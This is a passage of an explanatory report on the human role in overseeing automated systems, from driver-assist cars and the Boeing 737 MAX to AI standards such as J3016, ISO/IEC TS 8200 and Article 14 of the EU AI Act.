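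If the system is the car plus a trained driver, the engineers must also specify the driver's eyesight, knowledge of the car's limits, and time to take over after a warning. To verify these, they need to test a sample of trained drivers who sit through an hour of uneventful motorway driving before the lane markings disappear. The driving school becomes an enabling system. The next section discusses whether anyone can write and test requirements for a person as they would for a brake.

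An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of boundary matters. Suppose the car drifts out of its lane three seconds after it loses the markings. The warning sounds after half a second, as specified, which leaves the driver two and a half seconds to take the wheel, but drivers in tests take four seconds. The car alone passes because the warning was on time. The car plus its instructions also passes, because the handbook tells the driver to steer when the warning sounds, and steering works. A requirement fails only if engineers put the driver inside the boundary, because they then test whether the driver steers in time, and the car leaves its lane a second and a half before that happens. The failure comes from the car and driver in combination, which fits another definition in SEBoK's glossary. That definition, from the fellows of INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers,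 says that the parts of a system together show behaviour that the individual parts do not.

The boundary also changes how engineers describe the driver's role, and what it means if no driver is available.

| Boundary | A driver who approves a lane change | A driver who monitors lane keeping | No driver available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | An outside source of a signal that the car must wait for | An outside influence, for which the car needs working override controls | Nothing is missing from the system, but the specification should state what the car does without input |
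| Car plus instructions | An outsider carrying out a procedure that belongs to the system | An outsider whom the instructions tell to watch and step in | Somebody has broken the instructions |
| Car plus trained driver | An element whose activity the lane change needs | An element that has to detect problems and correct them in time | An element of the system is missing |

In every row, the driver is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for lane keeping, so being in the loop is not the same as being inside the system. A trained driver can also be an element of the system and still be out of the loop for emergency braking at a fixed sensitivity.

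The UK government's project guidance, Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, counts a system as complete only if it includes the personnel needed for "self-sufficient use in its intended environment". By that test, a car that needs someone to watch it is an incomplete system without a driver.

A carmaker could reply that it cannot select or train its customers. A taxi firm can select and train its drivers, and test them again every year. So the carmaker might reasonably treat the car and its instructions as its system-of-interest, while the taxi firm might treat the car and its driver as its own. Private buyers are a problem because there may be no organisation that treats the car and driver as one system and tests them together. A driving licence shows that the driver once passed a test, but probably not in a car that steers itself.

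### Does an operator act on a system or within it?

Halligan (2015) returned to the subject in *Application Guidance on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288:2015*, calling the new edition a huge improvement overall but writing that its definition of an operator "defies common sense". In his view, an operator performs operations on a system. For example, a car carries the load in its boot from A to B, and the driver only controls the car. He rated the fault four on a scale of ten, well below the ten he gave the section on risk management.

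He accepted that an operator can be a system element, but found Note 2 misleading because it does not clearly distinguish two systems, the car itself and the larger system whose elements are the car and its operator.

Halligan is right if the system is the car alone, since a driver outside the boundary can only act on it. If the system is the car plus its driver, the official definition makes sense, because steering and watching the road are among that system's own operations. Halligan's "acts on" fits a driver who confirms a lane change, but it leaves out most of what a monitor does. A driver who monitors the car for two hours and never needs to step in has done nothing to the car, yet has done a job that the car and driver together depend on.

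Halligan writes that companies commonly draw the system boundary around the technology and its operating instructions, and leave the operator outside. They accept responsibility for how the car behaves when the driver operates it correctly, but not when the driver goes against the instructions. This is one engineer's account of common practice. A court does not have to accept a boundary that the company drew.

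Still, if the driver is outside the system boundary, the maker has no reason to test whether people can meet the requirements its handbook places on them. The maker can easily add "watch the road at all times" to the handbook, and every lapse of attention then counts as incorrect operation.

Note 3 looks like an answer to Halligan because it allows both "on" and "of", but it does not state which word goes with which boundary. One reading is that if the instructions are inside the boundary, a driver who follows them is carrying out the system's own procedures, and so performs operations "of" it. But in the arrangement Halligan describes, the instructions are inside and the driver is outside, acting "on" the system. Engineers therefore have to state whether the driver and the instructions are each inside the boundary.

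The 2023 revision kept, word for word, the definition of an operator that Halligan criticised. Note 3 is not new either, since all three notes appear in a companion guide (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018) that credits them to the 2015 edition. The visible change in Note 2 is from "may be considered" an element to "can be considered". In these standards "may" marks a permission, so the note now describes a possibility instead of granting permission. The change seems to be editorial. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), a later edition of the companion guide, credits the 2023 edition but still has "may" in Note 1, where the 2023 edition has "can".

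The examples of stakeholders differ more substantially. The 2018 guide listed users, developers, trainers, maintainers, others with a working connection to the system, and regulatory bodies. The 2023 edition adds "people influenced positively or negatively by a system". A pedestrian who crosses in front of the car is now plainly a stakeholder, despite being outside all three boundaries and having no part in any of the car's loops.

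## Can a person be engineered like any other part of a system?

Engineers can specify a person's job, choose and train people for it, measure how often they fail, and redesign the job if they fail too often. But they cannot manufacture the person or list in advance everything that person will have to judge. The drivers in the earlier lane-keeping example needed four seconds to take the wheel. If the driver is a system element, the design has to account for those four seconds, just as it accounts for the stopping distance of the brakes, by making the car warn sooner or drift more slowly.

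### Requirements for people

Human systems integration is the discipline that deals with such facts. Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, in *Human Systems Integration*, trace it to the US military, where projects used to concentrate on the technology and rely on training to prepare the people. The equipment was often hard to use and maintain, so it needed large crews and long training and carried a higher risk of catastrophic loss. In 1986 the US Army began a programme called MANPRINT to account for people in the design from the start. The rest of the US Department of Defense later adopted the approach, as did other armed forces and civilian agencies.

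The department divides the work into seven domains. Three of them cover safety and occupational health, protection from attack, and living conditions. The other four apply directly to anyone who supervises a machine. For the control room of a driverless taxi company, they might lead to requirements like these:

- Manpower: enough staff to answer every call from a taxi at the busiest hour, with cover for breaks and illness.
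- Personnel: eyesight good enough for the camera feeds, and some experience of driving in city traffic.
- Training: practice at stopping a taxi in a simulator, repeated often enough that the skill does not fade.
- Human factors engineering: a screen that shows which taxi needs help, and a stop button that nobody can confuse with another control.

These choices affect one another. A clearer screen may shorten training, but a smaller staff increases the workload and may cancel out the screen's benefit. Schwartz and colleagues therefore want one engineer to coordinate the domains and have enough authority to change the rest of the design.

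Schwartz and colleagues also want tests to include people. Their example is an air defence radar, whose overall measure might be the probability of detecting a target. Two supporting measures could be the radar's resolution and the operator's ability to identify what is on the screen. A high-resolution radar with an unreadable display would do well on the first and badly on the second. They add that the overall measure should come from a realistic mission with representative users, so testing only with the engineers who built the radar would not be enough.

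### How likely is a second check to fail?

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will get their tasks wrong, so that engineers can include human error when they calculate a plant's overall risk. It is still in use, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) has a section on it. One of the most widely used methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The draft of its manual, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), includes a section called "The Human as a System Component".

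An analyst who follows the handbook describes the plant, the staff and their tasks, then estimates how likely each error is and how likely it is to go undetected. The analyst then estimates the consequences, proposes changes to the plant and repeats the exercise. Long hours, poor labels on valves, stress and lack of skill all affect the estimates. Swain and Guttmann thought their numbers were good enough for comparing different arrangements within a plant, but only for "gross comparisons among plants".

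THERP's treatment of dependence is its most useful part for human oversight. Suppose an operator closes the wrong valve 10% of the time, and a colleague who checks the valves misses a mistake 10% of the time. If the two failures are independent, both happen only 1% of the time. But if a misleading label fooled the operator, it may well fool the colleague too. THERP has five levels of dependence, and the analyst picks one by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second person fails, given that the first has failed. In the table, *k* is the chance that the second person would fail independently.

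| Dependence | Formula | If *k* is 10% | If *k* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 22.9% | 15.1% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) combines the five formulas into one. If *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, and *k* is the ordinary chance of failure, the chance of a second failure is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. This is a weighted average of certain failure and *k*, where *a* is 1/20 at low dependence, 1/7 at moderate and 1/2 at high.

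The last column shows why a better checker may not help much. At high dependence, a colleague who is ten times as careful reduces the chance of a second failure only from 55% to 50.5%. With the original colleague, lowering the dependence from high to low reduces that chance to 14.5%. Having the colleague check the water flow instead of reading the same label might achieve this.

The formulas look more exact than they are. According to Yang and Park, the weights never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from experiments in which students started up a simulated reactor. For one pair of steps, four of twelve students failed the first, and one of those four also failed the second, a dependence of about 25%. Their eight example pairs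 range from 20% to 100%, but one of the 100% results comes from a single student who failed both steps. Every pair includes at least one student who failed both steps, so the list cannot show how often dependence is absent. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

In a newer NRC model, published in 2021, analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. This gives them a reason for the dependence as well as its level.

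THERP's formulas cover people in a nuclear power plant who follow other people's work or their own. Applying them to a person who checks a machine extends their original use, and the student experiments do not test that extension. Suppose a bank's software has wrongly flagged 1,000 honest payments, and an analyst who judged them from scratch would wrongly block 100. At high dependence, the same analyst would block 550. An analyst who sees only the software's score is probably closer to high dependence than one who telephones the customer, and automation bias would increase the dependence further. The formulas do not give the right level of dependence for a particular analyst, so a bank would have to measure it by adding known mistakes to the analyst's queue.

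### The pilots in Boeing's safety assessment

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a machine's failure also made the human response harder. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The pilots were on the loop because MCAS acted by default and they could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

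The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, lists four assumptions about the pilots:

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
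- They would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing used these assumptions about pilots for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. They led Boeing to rate an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the safety requirements were for the equipment, procedures and training.

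Boeing did test the assumptions with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how the pilots responded, but it did not simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS. In the real flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered both MCAS and several warnings that the simulator pilots did not face. The captain's control column shook, which is normally a sign that the aircraft is close to a stall, and alerts appeared because the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

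Three crews faced the fault, and each responded differently. The first was flying a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018. After countering several nose-down movements, they noticed the pattern and used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. When the captain switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so the captain disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

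On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than twenty nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

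The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots. Its findings relied on preliminary accident reports. In an NTSB announcement, chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. The findings are evidence about the assumptions, but they do not settle what each crew should have done.

In THERP's terms, Boeing's simulator test left out dependence. The sensor fault caused the first failure and made a second one more likely, but the test measured the pilots' response "regardless of underlying cause". Boeing engineered the human part poorly, which doesn't prove that it can't be done well. A company could make a similar mistake with a mechanical part, for example by testing brakes only on dry roads.

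The NTSB's seven recommendations follow this reasoning. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and to limit the harm when pilots do something the manufacturer did not expect. It also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to require displays that make the most urgent action clear. A joint FAA and industry study had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification still did not require them.

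Even with better tests, a single "pilot response" would still be hard to specify, because the two Lion Air crews flew the same aircraft with the same fault and only one crew landed it.

### Roles and the people who fill them

Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), four philosophers at Delft University of Technology, raised a deeper objection in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*. They first draw the system boundary around whatever the system needs for its intended function, provided that somebody can design it. A tyre on an aircraft's landing gear works without a person inside its boundary, but an aircraft needs a pilot, so the pilot is part of the aircraft system. Civil aviation also needs licensing bodies, insurers and laws, so these are part of the civil aviation system.

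Passengers are not part of the system. An autopilot can replace a pilot, but replacing the passengers with a machine would make no sense, because the aircraft flies for their sake. Someone who drives to work is both driver and user, but is part of the car's transport system only as its driver. By this rule, the carmaker from the previous section cannot leave the driver outside the system boundary merely because it does not choose its customers.

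The rule is hard to apply to people. A pilot is clearly necessary, but Kroes and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is doubtful whether anybody can design a person, as opposed to changing the person's behaviour through training. They also point out that people inside a system can redesign it. If the bank's analysts agreed to approve every block under €50 without reading the file, they would change the payment filter without touching its software. The rule also assumes that a system has a definite function, but an airport's owners, airlines and neighbours may disagree about what the airport is for.

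Franssen developed the point about people in a later chapter, using the Dutch army of the late sixteenth century as an example of engineers trying to design behaviour. Its instructors divided the firing of a gun into 43 movements, each with its own command, and drilled soldiers until they responded like machines. In *Philosophy of engineering*, Franssen finds the same attitude in the 2002 edition of ISO/IEC 15288. One of the standard's diagrams shows an aircraft's crew as a box beside the hardware and doesn't indicate that this box contains people.

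Franssen writes, "People do not coincide with the roles they fulfil." A person can dispute whether the situation is the one the instructions describe, and has goals and responsibilities that the instructions leave out. The point does not depend on people making mistakes, since hardware fails too.

Franssen's example is the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. Both had a collision avoidance system, which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the crew of a Russian Tupolev to descend. A second later, the Tupolev's system told them to climb. They obeyed the controller. The other aircraft, a Boeing 757 freighter, was also descending, as its system had instructed. Everyone on both aircraft died. German investigators found at least ten regulations that the crew could have taken as having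 priority, and these conflicted with one another.

Pilots must now follow the collision avoidance system even if the controller tells them otherwise. An engineer would see this rule as filling a gap in the instructions. Franssen objects that the captain still has final responsibility for the aircraft and so should not have to obey any instruction blindly, especially as the system can fail when more than two aircraft are involved. The new rule would have prevented this collision, but it could cause another if the captain knows the system is wrong and has to follow it anyway.

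In a later chapter of the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Handbook of Ethics, Values and Technological Design*, Franssen argues that designers deliver such systems incomplete, because they design only the operator's role and the customer has to find someone to fill it. That person is only partly a component, and is often there to keep the system working "come what may". Franssen (2015), in *Sociotechnische systemen als hybride systemen*, quotes a similar complaint from two engineers, Mitchell and Roberts, about their own profession. They were surprised how often designers consider operators only at the very end, and then give them the job of filling the gaps between the computers.

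An operator in this position is told to follow the procedure, but also to save the system if the procedure is wrong, and these instructions can conflict. Engineers can test whether the operator follows the procedure. To test whether the operator would save the system when the procedure is wrong, they would need to know in advance where the procedure will fail, and then they could correct it.

*Limits to systems engineering* (Ottens, 2010) extends the criticism from operators to laws. It examines how three leading systems engineering texts, including the 2002 edition of ISO/IEC 15288, define what belongs inside a system. The texts treat a function as a predictable relation between inputs and outputs, so anything engineers can control in that way can be an element. Operators qualify because training and instructions give engineers some control over them, but users and legislation do not qualify.

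Ottens's example is Europe's electricity network. Engineers built power lines across borders so that countries could help each other when a power station failed. Governments then opened the market, and traders began to use the same lines for large sales over long distances. The new rules changed where the current flowed, although the engineering texts treated law as an outside limit on the design. In September 2003, a line failed on the Swiss–Italian border, which led to a blackout that affected more than 50 million people. Heavy cross-border trade had added to the load on the lines.

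The 2002 standard acknowledged that human behaviour is often hard to predict, and the 2023 edition's long list of possible elements includes people and procedures. Ottens argues that a longer list is not enough, because the method cannot describe how a law or an expectation affects the rest of the system. This argument is strongest for laws and markets and weaker for operators, because engineers have far more experience measuring what an operator does at a control panel.

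### What engineers can reply

The practices that Schwartz and colleagues describe suggest an answer to the Delft criticism, although they do not discuss it. Engineers can write a requirement for everyone likely to fill a role without believing that people coincide with their roles. For instance, they can require that 99% of trained drivers take the wheel within four seconds of a warning after an hour of uneventful driving. Testing that requirement takes differences between drivers into account. Franssen concedes that many, if not most, attempts to remove the friction caused by operators' freedom have succeeded.

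The requirement also lets engineers respond when people fail to meet it. Engineers can change the warning, the training or the choice of drivers, or stop relying on the driver if none of these works.

Such tests are expensive, though, and prove less than similar tests of hardware. If 100 drivers all take the wheel in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 drivers with no failures. A machine can test the same brake pedal thousands of times overnight, but each driver test needs a new driver, because someone who has taken it before knows that a warning is coming.

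The reply also covers only situations that somebody thought to stage. Boeing's pilots faced a situation that the simulator tests had left out, and the crew over Überlingen faced one that the regulations had not settled. Brakes can also fail in unforeseen conditions, but a human supervisor, unlike a brake, is there partly to work out what to do in them.

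## How do standards for AI and automated driving define the human role?

The main standard for automated driving defines the human role by who drives, who watches the road and who takes over when something goes wrong. The AI standards mostly describe how someone outside a system can control it, though two drafts now deal with human oversight directly. None of these standards or drafts bases its definitions on the three loop terms, so readers have to work out which role each document describes.

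### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, is the source of the "levels" that carmakers and journalists refer to. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the current version with ISO, and the two also published a technically equivalent text under a joint number, ISO/SAE (2021).

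J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), by how the "dynamic driving task" is divided. This task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, and signalling, but not choosing a destination. The fallback is a separate job, in which someone or something must either take over the driving or bring the car to a stable stop. It is needed when the system fails or when the car is about to leave the conditions its maker designed the feature for, such as motorways in good weather.

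| While the feature is on | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls speed? | The system | The system | The system |
| Who watches the road and responds to it? | The driver, with limited help from the system | The system | The system |
| Who is the fallback? | The driver | The person, after a request or an obvious failure | The system |
| What is the person in the driver's seat? | A driver | A "fallback-ready user" | A passenger |

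The lane-keeping car in the earlier examples is at level 2. Its driver supervises, which in J3016 means monitoring the feature, correcting it and doing the rest of the driving. This usually puts the driver on the loop. But another of J3016's level 2 examples is a parking feature that moves the car only while a person outside it holds down a button on the key. That person is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because the car cannot move without them. The level therefore does not determine whether a person is in or on the loop.

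### The person who need not watch

At Level 3, the fallback-ready user does not have to supervise the car, but has to respond when it issues a "request to intervene". J3016 calls the required state of mind receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring. For example, someone can notice a fire alarm without monitoring it.

The fallback-ready user can stop watching the road, but must also pay enough attention to the car to react to some failures without an alert. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and steer onto the hard shoulder. If the glass falls out of a wing mirror, nobody expects the user to notice, because the loss is not obvious and does not affect the automated driving.

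After a level 3 system issues a request to intervene, it keeps driving for "at least several seconds". J3016 requires enough time for an appropriate response but does not set a figure, and experiments have to determine how much time people need. If the user does nothing, the vehicle may stop in its lane. J3016 classes this stop as a function of the vehicle, separate from the automated driving system. A level 3 system need not be able to reach a safe stop by itself in every case.

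The level 3 user fits awkwardly into the loop roles. During normal driving, this person is on the loop, because the system drives by default and has to disengage immediately if the user asks. When the fallback is due, the car needs the user to act, much as a process at an approval gate needs an approver. But a car on a motorway keeps moving, unlike a process held at a gate, so the user has as little time as someone with a veto window. Under Merat and colleagues' attention-based definition, the same user is out of the loop for most of the journey.

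J3016's roles also describe what the design expects of people, whatever they actually do. J3016 defines the fallback-ready user as someone who "is receptive" to requests, but a user who falls asleep still has that role, so the definition must describe what the user is supposed to do. The manufacturer assigns the level of automation, and SAE International accepts that no complete set of tests could verify it. A prototype designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver has to supervise every trip. The level therefore doesn't show whether anyone is supervising a given car at a given moment.

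At level 4, the person in the driver's seat has no duties while the feature is on, and may sleep. Depending on the car, the system may delay a request to disengage, or the maker may rule out human takeover altogether to reduce the risk of a crash. A level 4 taxi can still have a person in the loop remotely. In one of J3016's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The assistant does not steer or brake, but the car waits for the instruction before moving.

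J3016 imposes no requirements. Under its definitions, a feature that sometimes depends on a remote person for the fallback is not level 4, but this classification does not imply that the feature is unsafe. The document is for engineers, lawyers, journalists and the public, and it avoids several words that these groups use differently, such as "control", which means different things to lawyers and control engineers. It also does not use or define "operator", which ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 defines.

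### What counts as autonomous?

J3016 also rejects "autonomous", on the grounds that even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), numbered ISO/IEC 22989, keeps the word but gives it a very demanding meaning. This vocabulary is for laypeople as well as experts, and for committees that write other standards. It defines three terms that matter here:

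- An automated system functions without human intervention under specified conditions.
- A heteronomous system operates under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight.
- An autonomous system can change its own goal, or the domain it is meant for, without any of these.

A driverless taxi is autonomous in this sense only if it can change its own purpose, for example from carrying passengers to delivering goods. Most of the weapons that Human Rights Watch calls fully autonomous would probably count only as automated, because they select targets but do not set their own purpose.

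The definitions do not cover the bank's payment filter if nobody can stop or monitor it. The filter is not autonomous, because its goal is fixed, but it is not heteronomous in the ordinary sense of the definition either, because nothing outside constrains it. A later specification, discussed below, covers this case by extending heteronomy to systems with no external control. As a result, calling a system "heteronomous" does not guarantee that anyone can stop it.

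ISO/IEC 22989 also has a scale of automation whose six steps have nearly the same names as J3016's. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a study of general-purpose AI, reproduces the scale and points out that how closely a system is supervised is separate from who or what supervises it. Under "conditional automation", the counterpart of level 3, the system performs a specific task over a sustained period while an "external agent", which need not be human, is ready to take over. Under "full automation", the system can complete its whole mission without outside help. This does not rule out human interruption, so a fully automated system can still have a human on the loop.

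Researchers have since applied the driving levels to AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, describes an adaptation of J3016 by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in which the person at level 2 must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time. The survey also includes a scale based on the user's role, in which the level 3 user is a "consultant" who may have no way to take control from the agent directly. A driver at J3016 level 3 can take the wheel at once, so the same level number can mean very different powers to intervene.

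### Handing over control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), widened the meaning of heteronomy. It explains to organisations that develop or use AI systems what has to happen technically before anyone can take over.

TS 8200 calls whoever exercises control the "controller", which can be an authorised human or another external agent. A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can act, such as a switch. When a remote driver takes over a taxi, the taxi's software releases the steering and brakes, and the remote driver takes control of them. TS 8200 calls these steps disengagement and engagement of control, and together they make up a transfer. A transfer only changes who holds the controls, so completing one does not mean that anyone has braked. Engagement can include a confirmation, which would help to prevent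 a gap between the software releasing control and the driver taking over.

A controllable system must show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. Both conditions concern the machine, so an automated taxi could meet them with an untrained person at the console or no one at all. TS 8200 therefore describes controllability as a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight and leaves the human role to other documents.

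TS 8200 mentions "human-in-the-loop" mechanisms without defining them, but it provides a good way to separate the roles. It distinguishes a necessary condition for a change of state, without which the change cannot happen, from a sufficient condition, which brings the change about by itself. An analyst's approval at a gate is necessary for blocking a payment. A command from an analyst on the loop to release a payment is sufficient to release it, provided that the filter executes the command.

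TS 8200 is less clear about what a controller should prevent. It defines a safe state as one without unwanted consequences or loss of control. But in one of its examples, a lending system refuses a loan because it has wrongly predicted that the applicant will not repay, and this counts as a failure that does not put the system into an unsafe state. The applicant would surely call the refusal an unwanted consequence. A bank that told its overseers to keep the system in safe states could miss errors that harm its customers.

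TS 8200 also states that designers cannot list every state of a deep learning system, because they cannot determine all its possible outputs in advance. A display based on their list may therefore omit the situation in which the controller is most needed. ISO/IEC describes the document mainly as guidance, although one clause sets requirements for controllability, including separate ones for systems that keep learning while in use.

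### Two drafts on human oversight

The draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers control by people, whereas TS 8200 leaves open whether the controller is a person. The draft's full text is not public, but according to its published scope, it extends TS 8200 and applies to all types of organisation. It uses "human oversight" for human control and monitoring of AI systems. The scope does not mention "human-in-the-loop" or "human-on-the-loop", and the title indicates guidance rather than requirements. The formal enquiry on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and ISO/IEC's German consultation ran until 16 February 2026. As of December 2026, the public record showed no later step and no final version.

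The European draft, EN 18229-3, goes further by covering requirements as well as terms, concepts and guidance. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. BSI, Britain's standards body, released it for comment on 30 July 2026, according to the catalogue entry for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The German consultation ran from August to 7 October. According to the public record, EN 18229-3 was also still a draft in December 2026.

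The full text is on sale but not freely available. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, is public and quite detailed. It lists three kinds of oversight measure:

- Continuous monitoring resembles the supervision that J3016 expects of a level 2 driver.
- Alert-triggered intervention resembles the job of a level 3 user, who waits for a request.
- Retrospective review has no counterpart among J3016's driving roles. It corresponds to what Baum and Laux call asynchronous oversight, if the reviewer can change the system afterwards.

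None of the draft's headings uses the terms "in the loop" or "on the loop", but its rules for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, appear to call for a human in the loop. One clause covers technically preventing "unreviewed identification outputs", which seems to mean an approval gate built into the software. Other clauses cover the reviewers' competence and independence.

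Other headings in the draft concern problems from earlier sections, such as the time available to react, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. The draft also lists four actions an overseer may need to take: disregard an output, override it, reverse it, or move the system to a safe state. A clause on measures left to the deployer includes limits on the remaining risk. The headings do not show how strict these limits are, but strict limits would prevent a provider from making a dangerous product acceptable just by writing "monitor at all times" in the manual.

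Human oversight became a separate part in 2026. When an early consultation closed in November 2024, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to the Serbian standards body, ISS (2025). *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, still placed oversight in Part 1 in February 2026. By March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, and by the end of May DIN had a project for a Part 3 on human oversight alone. Part 1 now covers only logging, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

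These notices do not give a reason for the split. It may be intended to let each part follow a separate duty in the EU AI Act, since Part 3 has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act. Separate parts also let a committee finish one subject without waiting for agreement on the others.

### The nearest equivalents

The matches below are approximate, because the standards classify tasks, machines or measures, whereas the loop terms classify a person's power over a decision.

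| Standard | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | A person holding the button during remote parking, or a remote assistant whose instruction a stopped car needs | A level 2 driver who supervises, or a level 3 user during normal driving | A level 4 passenger in a car that does not allow a takeover | Definitions only |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | No direct equivalent; "assistance", where the system helps an operator, is closest | An external agent under partial or conditional automation, if that agent is human | Full automation, but only if nobody can interrupt it | Definitions and concepts |
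| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | A human controller whose instruction is a necessary condition for a change of state | A human controller who can take over or issue a command that changes the state | The "out of control state", in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions, though this is a fault and not a planned role | Mainly guidance, with a clause of requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | "Human control", if the system has to wait for it | "Human control and monitoring" while the system runs by default | None in the public scope | Guidance |
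| EN 18229-3 (draft) | Review of a biometric identification before the system releases it | Continuous monitoring or alert-triggered intervention | Cases where real-time intervention is impossible, with retrospective review as a possible check afterwards | Requirements and guidance |

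## What do laws and military rules require of the person overseeing?

Some laws on automated systems require that a person be able to understand the system and stop it. Others restrict decisions that a machine makes without any human involvement. Both kinds of rule can apply to the same software, so a bank that uses it can comply with one and violate the other.

### What an overseer must be able to do under the EU AI Act

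The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education, policing or credit scoring (Annex III). The credit category includes software that scores loan applicants but excludes software that detects financial fraud, so the duties would probably not apply to the bank's payment filter.

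Article 14 sets out the duties in five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces. Under the first, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The second gives the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The third lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The fourth lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

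| Point | The overseer must be able to | In a bank's loan department |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice when something is wrong | Know that the software has little data on self-employed people, and notice if it starts refusing nearly all of them |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Wonder why a month has passed without a single disagreement with the software |
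| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 30 means a 30% chance of default or a place in the bottom third of applicants |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grant a loan that the software would refuse |
| (e) | Intervene in the system, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar | Stop all automatic refusals after a faulty update |

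These are abilities, and a provider can supply all of them to a loan officer who never uses any. Points (d) and (e) describe the powers of a person on the loop, but Article 14 does not use the loop terms, and a system with an approval gate could also comply.

The fifth paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification, does prohibit the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

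As with the valve checks in THERP, the second person adds less if the same thing can mislead both. If each officer wrongly accepts 10% of false matches, both accept 1% of them when their errors are independent and 5.5% when dependence is high. The word "separately" should stop one officer from countersigning the other's decision, but both may still be looking at the same blurred photograph.

EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, but a police force could argue that finding a second qualified officer takes too long in an urgent search.

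### The deployer's duties and the new dates

The provider cannot choose who oversees the system, so the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A loan officer who needs a manager's permission to overrule the software arguably lacks that authority. The article does not specify hours of training or a maximum number of cases per person, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

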